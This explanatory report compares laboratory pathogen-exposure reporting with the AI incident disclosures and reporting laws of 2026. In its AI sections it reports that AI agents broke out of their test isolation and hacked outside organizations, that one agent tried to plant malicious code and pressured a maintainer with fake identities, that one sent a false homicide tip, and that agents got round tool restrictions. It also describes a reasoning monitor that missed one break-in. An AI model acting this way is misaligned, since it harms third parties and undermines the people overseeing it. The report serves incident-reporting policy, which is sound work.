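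The agency's staff interpreted these changes favourably. Abalos and colleagues thought that the low rate in 2022 could reflect greater vigilance and better knowledge of safety. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) attributed the later rise partly to the return to normal work and partly to laboratories' greater familiarity with reporting, after the agency had run webinars, courses and inspections. Either explanation could be right for its year. But if a fall in reports is taken to mean safer work and a rise to mean better reporting, the count cannot be used to detect worsening safety.

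Infections are harder to overlook than exposures, but too few were reported to support a conclusion. Laboratories reported two incidents with a suspected infection in 2022, four with a suspected or confirmed infection in 2023, and three in 2024.

### Incidents that the Canadian figures miss

During one on-site inspection, the agency's inspectors found unreported exposure incidents from 2016 to 2023. Nafees and colleagues do not say how many, but their average for 2016 to 2022 implies a total of about 371 exposures, ten more than the 361 the agency had counted a few months earlier. Late reports from this inspection may account for some of the ten.

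Inspectors can find only incidents that someone wrote down. At the 2024 rate, the average license holder reports one exposure about every 15 years. That seems low, even allowing for many small laboratories, given how often laboratory staff report spills and needlesticks in surveys.

Private companies may also underreport incidents. In 2023 they held 533 licenses and reported four exposure incidents, while universities held 216 licenses and reported 32, about 20 times as many per license. The difference could also arise because companies do less risky work, have fewer staff or train them better. In 2024, each exposure incident at a company affected four people on average, more than in any other sector. Omitting accidents that involved only one person would raise this average, but so would a few large incidents.

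Some infections also begin without anyone noticing an incident. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,058 people affected from 2016 through 2024. Of these, 36 had a suspected or confirmed infection or developed antibodies. For 11 of the 36, the laboratory did not know how the microbe had entered the body. Only a third of the 36 had an occupational health consultation within a week of exposure, compared with 62 percent of those who stayed well. Many of the 36 probably did not know they had been exposed until they felt ill.

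Canada's reporting system covers only some near misses. A needlestick that infects nobody counts as an exposure, so most of the published incidents are near misses in the ordinary sense. But a needle that goes through a glove and misses the finger exposes nobody, so the duty to report exposures does not apply. Since November 2021 laboratories have also been able to report incidents voluntarily, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 such reports. These cover other events, such as accidents with untreated patient samples, with group 1 microbes, or in laboratories exempt from licensing. The agency lists no category for an event in which nobody was exposed and no microbe escaped or went missing.

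The annual reports divide results by sector and do not name institutions, so readers can learn that public health laboratories have the highest rate but not how a particular laboratory is doing. The agency has also released data on incidents and on its inspections through the Government of Canada's open-data portal, where outsiders can analyze them.

Laboratories can learn from the totals even without names. *Neisseria meningitidis*, which killed the two American microbiologists in 2000, was the microbe most often involved in Canadian exposures in 2024. It accounted for eight of the 75 known microbes and toxins, and none of the eight led to a reported infection. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues found that staff had often examined culture plates on an open bench before they knew what was growing on them. CDC had learned much the same lesson from its 16 pooled cases. Knowing this has not yet solved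 the problem in Canada, where laboratories had also reported eight exposures to the bacterium in 2023.

### USAMRIID and the pinholes

USAMRIID posted its incident figures for 2010 and 2011 in January 2013. It divided the number of incidents by the number of times staff entered its laboratories, which reflects the amount of work far better than the number of licenses does. The table gives the figures from USAMRIID's page. A potential exposure is an incident after which doctors monitored the worker as a precaution.

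| | Entries | Incidents | Incidents as a share of entries | Potential exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3, 2010 | 40,631 | 34 | 0.084% | 15 |
| BSL-3, 2011 | 39,429 | 32 | 0.081% | 9 |
| BSL-4, 2010 | 11,011 | 6 | 0.054% | 3 |
| BSL-4, 2011 | 11,489 | 30 | 0.261% | 1 |

By these figures, the rate of incidents in the highest-containment laboratories rose almost fivefold in a year. Staff there wear gloves under the heavy gloves attached to their pressurized suits. The outer gloves sometimes get small tears and pinholes, which do not put the worker at risk as long as the inner glove is intact. In 2011 the institute began to count such damage as an incident, to learn how well its equipment performed.

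The rest of the table supports this explanation. At the 2010 rate, 11,489 entries would have produced about six incidents, so the new rule probably accounts for most of the other 24. Potential exposures in the BSL-4 laboratories fell from three to one. The rate in the BSL-3 laboratories barely changed, which suggests that staff had not become generally more accident-prone or more willing to report. The institute also learned from the pinhole reports which types of glove performed badly, and it began to standardize the gloves across its laboratories.

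Claims Journal (2013) reports that mishaps with the suits rose from nine to 14 the next year, and potential exposures from one to six, though nobody fell ill. The counting rule does not explain this increase. The institute had found "performance issues" with one of its two types of suit, and the maker was redesigning it. With numbers this small, chance could also have played a part.

### What an institution gains by publishing first

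UTMB publishes individual incidents instead of rates. Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* (2025) describes the three that UTMB added for 2024. In August a worker uncapping a clean needle stuck it through the gloves and into a finger, just after handling a guinea pig infected with Chapare virus, which can cause a deadly hemorrhagic fever. The worker had disinfected the gloves, but not long enough to be sure the virus on them was dead. In October an unused needle stuck another worker who was about to draw blood from a rabbit infected with anthrax. In December a vial of Mayaro virus leaked in a machine that can create a mist. None of the workers became infected, and after the two needlesticks UTMB sent guidance on uncapping needles across the campus.

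The list also includes 66 earlier incidents, the oldest from 2002. Most American laboratories disclose incidents only when a journalist or someone else requests the records. UTMB says it keeps its list open to institutions, regulators and the public because it is committed to transparency.

An institution that publishes first can explain an incident before anyone else describes it. USAMRIID reported the pinholes on the same page as the alarming rate. Texas A&M lost that chance when the Sunshine Project broke the news of its infections, and the story became one about concealment. A state university such as UTMB also gives up less by publishing first than it might seem, since requesters may be able to get its records anyway. David Gillum, a biosafety consultant and former president of the field's professional association, told Houston Landing that openness builds public trust but also invites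 scrutiny. His opinion is reasonable, but neither UTMB nor USAMRIID has produced evidence that the public trusts it more because it publishes.

It is harder to tell whether staff keep reporting when they know that the public will read about it. USAMRIID's figures do not show this, because all the incidents from 2010 to 2012 took place before it first posted any. UTMB's three incidents in 2024 match its average of three a year since 2002, so there is no obvious sign that reporting has fallen. But an average could hide a decline, especially if the amount of research grew over the period.

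Boston University, which also has a BSL-4 laboratory, offers slightly better evidence. Its *Potential Exposure Incident Quarterly Reports* have covered the whole university since late 2021. Before that, it published incidents only from its high-containment building. Its *NEIDL Incident Report Q3 2021* (2021) includes a pinhole in a suit glove and a near miss in which someone entered a BSL-3 laboratory with no filter in their respirator. Staff were still reporting very small events almost four years later, when the *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) listed a drop of hydrogen peroxide on a forearm and a superficial cut from a clean razor blade. Publication had evidently not stopped everyone from reporting minor incidents, although these are easier to admit to than a mistake with a dangerous virus.

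The same log shows how publication could discourage people from reporting. It lists "employee behavior" as a root cause of both accidents and identifies one person as a doctoral student in periodontology. Colleagues could probably work out who that was from the date and the department. The Canadian totals do not expose anyone, but they leave out the details that would help readers learn from a single accident.

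Publicity may also affect which incidents an institution counts. UTMB leaves out incidents that its officials decide were not potential exposures, so its list might omit a pinhole that Boston University would publish. The 2024 entries suggest that UTMB uses a fairly low threshold, since both needles were clean and Mayaro virus normally spreads through mosquito bites. But readers cannot see which incidents the officials left out, whereas a Canadian inspector can compare a laboratory's internal record with what it reported.

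## AI incidents made public by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

In 2026 companies that develop AI also began to publish incidents under their own names, as the laboratories in Galveston and Boston do. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations to test what it can do and how it behaves. In many of these evaluations the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task on a computer by itself. The developer usually tries to isolate that computer from the outside world, much as a laboratory keeps a microbe inside a cabinet. An incident occurs when the isolation fails, or when the model does something on a real website or network that the test did not call for.

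A laboratory often learns of an accident only if somebody reports it. An AI evaluation leaves a transcript of what the model did, so the evidence exists even if nobody reports the incident, but someone still has to read the transcript to find it.

### How one disclosure led to the next

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had got into its systems, but did not name the culprit. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from one of its own models during a test, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

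PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs because of the OpenAI incident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into outside organizations' systems. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

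In a longer assessment on September 9, Anthropic (2026) corrected its July account. The first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious.

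Anthropic also corrected its account of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward believing this, despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own statements, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. The July account was also more comfortable for the company, because it attributed most of the fault to the network settings and little to the model. The American select agent rules handle the same trade-off between speed and thoroughness by requiring a notice within 24 hours and a full form within a week, so readers are less likely to mistake the first notice for a finding.

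Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, describes some of the changes that followed. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a new monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The post also discloses near misses in which models made use of other faulty setups without compromising any outside system. Outsiders would probably never have heard of these otherwise. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

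### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on July 28, during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to test the limits of what they could do. Some of the agents had acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published the report on August 4, a week after noticing the transfers.

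eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the totals. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. If those 43 runs are among the 122, only one of the other 79 runs went wrong. The attention that Anthropic received was therefore at least partly a response to how its model had behaved.

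This was public exposure in the sense used so far, since an authority named the two developers. But AISI was also reporting on itself, because it had chosen the test conditions and the agents had worked from its systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI calling the event "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". AISI could have responded more quietly, since the maintainer had rejected the code and nobody had been harmed.

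AISI then scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behavior and began building real-time monitoring and finer network controls into its tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Its hacking tests no longer include internet access by default.

The Record reported that the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had rattled policymakers and raised questions about who was liable and what developers should disclose. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely and said it looked forward to working with AISI on the incident.

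On October 23 both organizations published further analyses. AISI's paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project and drew broader lessons from the incident. Anthropic's assessment examined what the behavior revealed about the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intended. Denmark's accident investigation board had stopped sharing extra information once incident reports reached the press, but Anthropic kept cooperating with AISI after AISI had named it, and was able to publish its own account on the same day as AISI's. However, this is the experience of only one developer over three months, and Anthropic had a strong interest in knowing what its model had done.

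### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips on open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form as someone who might have information about a murder, and submitted it. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

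Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28 and notified the police on October 8. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of notification as October 7. The police learned of the tip from the company and only then found it in their records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story.

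The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip in its own records and nine passed afterward. Nine days is a long time to leave detectives with a false lead, if the tip had reached any. A promise not to punish anyone would have done little to shorten the first 72 days, since there is no sign that an employee knew about the tip and kept quiet.

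The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Some of the others were much smaller. For instance, Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. It had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had reached data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic said that in most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely.

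Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations whose websites were involved, and some details of each case, because the organizations had asked not to be named and identifying them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. In aviation and in most of the plans for laboratories, de-identification protects the people who report, but here it protected the outside organizations that Anthropic, the named reporter, had affected.

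Because of the omission, readers cannot check Anthropic's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police gave their own view, which was harsher. They agreed that their safeguards had limited the effect of the tip, but said that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pass off fabricated information as coming from a person with knowledge of a homicide.

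| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three Claude break-ins | from April | July | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | September 9 |
| AISI test | July | July 28, during the test | August 4 |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

The public heard of each incident within about six weeks of its discovery, and usually much sooner, but discovery could take more than half a year. AISI was the fastest to find an incident because its security team was watching the network, while Anthropic found its incidents by going back through transcripts. The delay in Anthropic's cases seems to have arisen mostly because nobody had looked, whereas underreporting in laboratories often begins with a person who knows about an incident and says nothing.

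### Whether disclosure cost Anthropic more than silence

In the Philadelphia case, disclosure almost certainly brought Anthropic worse publicity than silence would have. The tip was among the spam, and the police had no reason to search for it, so *q*, the chance in the reporting model that a hidden incident comes out, was close to zero. After Anthropic told the police, it received a public rebuke and a headline about furious officers. A competitor whose model had done the same thing would have avoided both if it had never checked.

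A developer that scans 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that scans none, so a reader who only counts disclosures will think the first developer is more dangerous. Ritterson and Casagrande described the same worry among American laboratories.

There is little evidence, however, that disclosure did Anthropic much harm. The police demanded stronger safeguards, but Fortune reported no fine or legal action. They complained partly about the delay, which earlier disclosure would have reduced. Anthropic could not have kept the British incident quiet, because AISI had detected it. Any new rules may also apply to every developer. When Anthropic made its July disclosure, the White House was days from a deadline to draw up a voluntary framework for advanced models, and staying silent would not have exempted a company from it.

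OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, also disclosed incidents. It had much less to gain from hiding its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had noticed it. But in September, OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in AI models, according to Fortune. It is unknown whether Google, Meta or the Chinese developers had similar incidents that year and did not disclose them. Coverage of these cases concentrates on the two companies that had disclosed something, as one would expect if companies benefit from staying silent, but also if the others had less to disclose.

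One part of this sequence favors publicity, since news of OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to search its records and find break-ins it might otherwise have missed. Something similar may have happened among American laboratories after the Texas A&M scandal. Anthropic also published quite trivial events in October, after more than two months of unflattering headlines.

These few cases cannot show how publicity affects later reporting. There is no count of AI incidents from before July 2026 to compare them with, and no group of developers who missed the publicity. If a company responded to the headlines by keeping its next incident private, or an employee decided not to mention something odd in a transcript, the public record would not show it.

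### Confidential access for METR

Anthropic also agreed to show outsiders material that it did not publish. Under an initial eight-week agreement announced in September, METR would independently investigate the four break-ins. It could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing the transcripts for METR, before the investigation began.

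Anthropic's correction of its July account suggests that such access can help investigators check a company's explanation. Readers in July had to rely on Anthropic's explanation of why Claude had attacked real targets, and the company later judged that explanation too strong. An investigator with the transcripts could have questioned it sooner, because the transcripts contained the evidence that the targets were real.

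In September Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, so anyone can check its analysis of that case. METR's access covers all four incidents and lets investigators ask employees about things a transcript leaves out.

Anthropic sometimes publishes information that reflects poorly on it. In its September assessment, it disclosed that a new set of monitors, which check a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The reasoning described the target as a simulation, and the monitors accepted that description. Even so, a company that chooses what to publish controls much of what the public can conclude, and only someone who has seen the unpublished material can judge whether the selection was fair.

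This kind of access differs from pilots' confidential reporting. A pilot decides what to tell NASA and gets some protection from penalties in return, whereas METR depends on what the company hands over and what employees choose to tell it. Permission to share confidential information is also not a promise that nobody will suffer for what they reveal. If METR bases a conclusion on material that stays confidential, the public will have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

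METR also has less authority than a CDC inspector, who can enter a select agent laboratory without its director's consent. Anthropic invited METR in, and both must agree to extend the investigation of the break-ins. A developer that disliked a critical review could decline to arrange another, much as companies left the NIH's biosafety system under pressure from the Sunshine Project.

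## Incident reporting rules and near-miss proposals for AI developers

When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold. Most of what the public knows about such events therefore comes from developers who disclosed them by choice or because someone else had already noticed.

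### What developers must report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains, or has begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning one built with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
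- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

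Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm, so it is the only kind of near miss that developers must report. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers and copied its files, its developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt, the damage reached the catastrophic scale or the agent had deceived the developer. American laboratories, by contrast, must report a needlestick with a select agent even if it infects nobody.

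A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary with anonymized totals.

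The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but face no fine under this law for failing to report.

SB 53 offers no immunity in return for a report. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, and an incident report may contain evidence that it did. Texas A&M faced a similar problem when an investigation of unreported infections expanded to 13 allegations. California has in effect copied the select agent system, which keeps reports from the public but lets them reach officials who can impose penalties.

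New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), so in December 2026 nobody has to report under it yet. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it did. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's.

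Reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which has had little time to prepare. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). The law directs the office to consider forwarding reports to the attorney general. On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). NASA has nearly the opposite role in aviation, where it stands between pilots and the agency that can punish them.

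Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI, lists incident reporting among the subjects all three regulate.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The other requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) deals only with high-risk systems and leaves the general-purpose models to other documents.

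A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An ordinary near miss falls outside the definition because it leads to none of these outcomes.

The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice turns this into specific deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the example of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Because the code covers cybersecurity breaches, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to count as a reportable incident in Europe than in California.

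act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that companies following the code must keep track of relevant information throughout a model's life, so that they have records when something goes wrong. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company which follows the code complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but a company that stays out still has the legal duty to report. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave August 2026 as the date from which the AI Office could enforce the rules for new models, and August 2027 for older ones.

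| | California | New York | European Union (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | since August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Public access to reports | exempt from records requests | exempt from records requests | protected as sensitive information |
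| Regular summary | yearly, anonymized, from 2027 | yearly, anonymized, from 2028 | none required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Near misses | some deception by a model | some deception by a model | not as such |
| Immunity for reporting | none | none | none |

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise about controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord followed disclosures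 by three of the signatories, including Meta, which reported a testing incident in August.

Mascellino's account mentions no duty to report an incident to the government, the public or other developers. An auditor who found a near miss would tell the board, and the information could stop there, much as reports in many laboratories stay in the institution's own log.

Pressure to widen the duties is growing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California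 still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

### Deadlines that start when someone looks

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours once they have the relevant facts. A developer that never searches its transcripts may therefore never trigger either deadline.

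Anthropic found the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police after 72 days. Neither state's law would have covered the tip, but a 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have given Anthropic until day 87 to report it, and a 72-hour deadline until day 75. That 12-day difference is small compared with the 72 days before anyone looked, so a duty to search logs regularly would probably have done more than a shorter deadline.

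A short deadline also makes the first account more likely to be wrong, as Anthropic's was in July. Both states let developers amend a report later, which reduces the problem if officials treat the first version as provisional.

### Employees who report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports monthly updates.

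Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. An engineer who maintains a test network might not be covered, even though they could be the first to see that the network is leaking. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But many near misses break no law and threaten no catastrophe, and employees who report those have little protection under either law.

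New York's act has no equivalent section. An early version had one, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the code of practice calls for whistleblower protections, and the AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025.

These rules are designed for an employee who accuses an employer, but no-blame reporting also has to protect an employee who reports their own mistake. If an engineer leaves an internet connection open and reports it, SB 53 does not stop the company from disciplining the engineer for the mistake itself, rather than for reporting it. The surveys of laboratory staff and nurses suggest that people worry a lot about this kind of blame.

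### Databases built from press reports

People who study AI incidents today mostly have to use public collections. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, lets anyone submit published accounts of harm or near harm, and its editors group accounts of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that scans news articles automatically. The European Commission's draft guidance says that reporting under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD's framework where possible, which would make official reports easier to compare with press coverage.

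The databases are useful for events that outsiders notice, such as a wrongful arrest based on face recognition or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. They preserve accounts that would otherwise be scattered, and they do not depend on a company's cooperation. But they can only contain what someone has published. Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police was in a spam folder, so no news scan could have found it before Anthropic disclosed it.

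Press reports also rarely explain causes in enough detail for an engineer to act on them. An article might report that a model escaped from its test environment without identifying the setting that allowed it. The number of entries depends on journalists' interest as well as on how often incidents occur. After the summer of 2026, an escape that would have received no coverage a year earlier could make headlines, so a rising count would be even harder to interpret than the select agent figures. Famous American companies probably attract more articles than obscure ones for the same event, which makes comparisons between developers unreliable.

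### Proposals for confidential sharing

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) went further and proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system based on the one in aviation. Shrishak objected that the press-based databases record incidents after the harm is done, while a near miss also shows how somebody prevented it.

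*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports, which resembles GAO's design for laboratories. California and New York have adopted two of these parts by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents and letting members of the public report them. California's SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, but it does not invite reports of near misses.

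The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often members use the agreement or whether they share anything embarrassing. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's incident became public, which suggests that no private warning had prompted an earlier search.

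The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss near misses at those meetings. METR's investigation of Anthropic involves another kind of confidential access, but it examines one company's incidents after they happen and has no standing arrangement for sharing lessons with the other companies.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange developers' confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The exchange could start quickly because New York's law lets its office send reports to other government bodies. This would help states without their own reporting laws, but developers would not learn what had gone wrong at other developers. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more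 likely. In the laboratory field, select agent data that CDC had given to Congress reached the press.

### How AI developers differ from laboratories and airlines

Removing names from incident reports would hide AI developers about as poorly as it hides laboratories that work on Ebola virus. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Even a report with no identifying details could have come from only a handful of companies, and mentioning the date or the model's abilities could identify which one. California's yearly summary will have the same problem if the office receives only two or three reports.

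Waiting to combine similar cases would be even less practical for AI developers than for laboratories, because AI models change so quickly that a lesson may be out of date before enough cases arrive. It may be better to withhold reports only from the public, as the nuclear industry does, and accept that developers will often recognize each other in them. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate, because one company's serious accident could bring new laws for all of them.

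A second difference is that most aviation reports come from individuals, who want to keep their licenses, while an AI incident report under the state laws comes from the company, which fears lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A government promise to waive fines might persuade a company to report, but it would not protect an engineer who expects to be fired by the company for reporting. Keeping the sender's name from the employer would help the engineer, although the manager of a small safety team may guess it anyway.

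A neutral body would therefore need to accept reports from both the company and its engineers. If the company and an engineer reported the same event, the body could also compare their accounts. It would have to be careful when asking questions, because a question that only one person's report could have prompted would identify that person.

AI developers keep logs, which make a hidden near miss easier to find than it would be in a laboratory if someone searches them well. But logs leave out much of what an investigator needs. They may show that a connection was open, but not that an engineer had warned about it a month earlier or that the team had skipped a check to meet a release date. Staff have to supply that information, and they are more likely to do so if they can speak without being blamed.

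Another obstacle to near-miss reporting is that competitors and litigants could use the reports against the company that filed them. A rival could cite a company's near miss to customers, or learn from a detailed report how the company trains and tests its models. SB 53 addresses a similar problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A near-miss system could use the same rule.

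Reports are harder to protect from lawsuits than from records requests. California and New York exempt them from records requests, but neither exemption protects them in court. Airlines left one confidential program after courts forced disclosures from it. American hospitals have stronger protection under a 2005 federal law, which generally keeps the analyses they send to approved patient safety organizations out of lawsuits. Patients' ordinary medical records can still be used as evidence. A similar law for AI would protect the explanation a company gave to a neutral body, but not the underlying transcripts. Injured people could still prove what happened, and the company would lose less by explaining it candidly.

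Competition law may also make lawyers cautious about private meetings between rival companies. Telling a rival about a faulty network setting is easy to defend, but agreeing to delay a product is harder, even for safety reasons. A neutral body that passes on only technical lessons would therefore carry less legal risk than open-ended meetings.

### One near miss under three systems

In an invented example, five developers build their isolated test computers with the same free software package. A new version has a default setting that leaves one route to the internet open. During a hacking test at one of the five, here called Northfield, a model finds the route and tries to log in to a medical supplier's server. Northfield's network filter blocks the attempt, and the supplier never notices it. The next morning, the engineer who installed the new version sees the alert, finds the cause and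 closes the route.

No law described above would clearly require Northfield to report this, because nobody suffered harm and the model did not deceive its developer. The other four developers need to know at once, since their filters may not block the same attempt. Pilots at other airlines needed the same kind of warning before the TWA crash in 1974 but did not get one.

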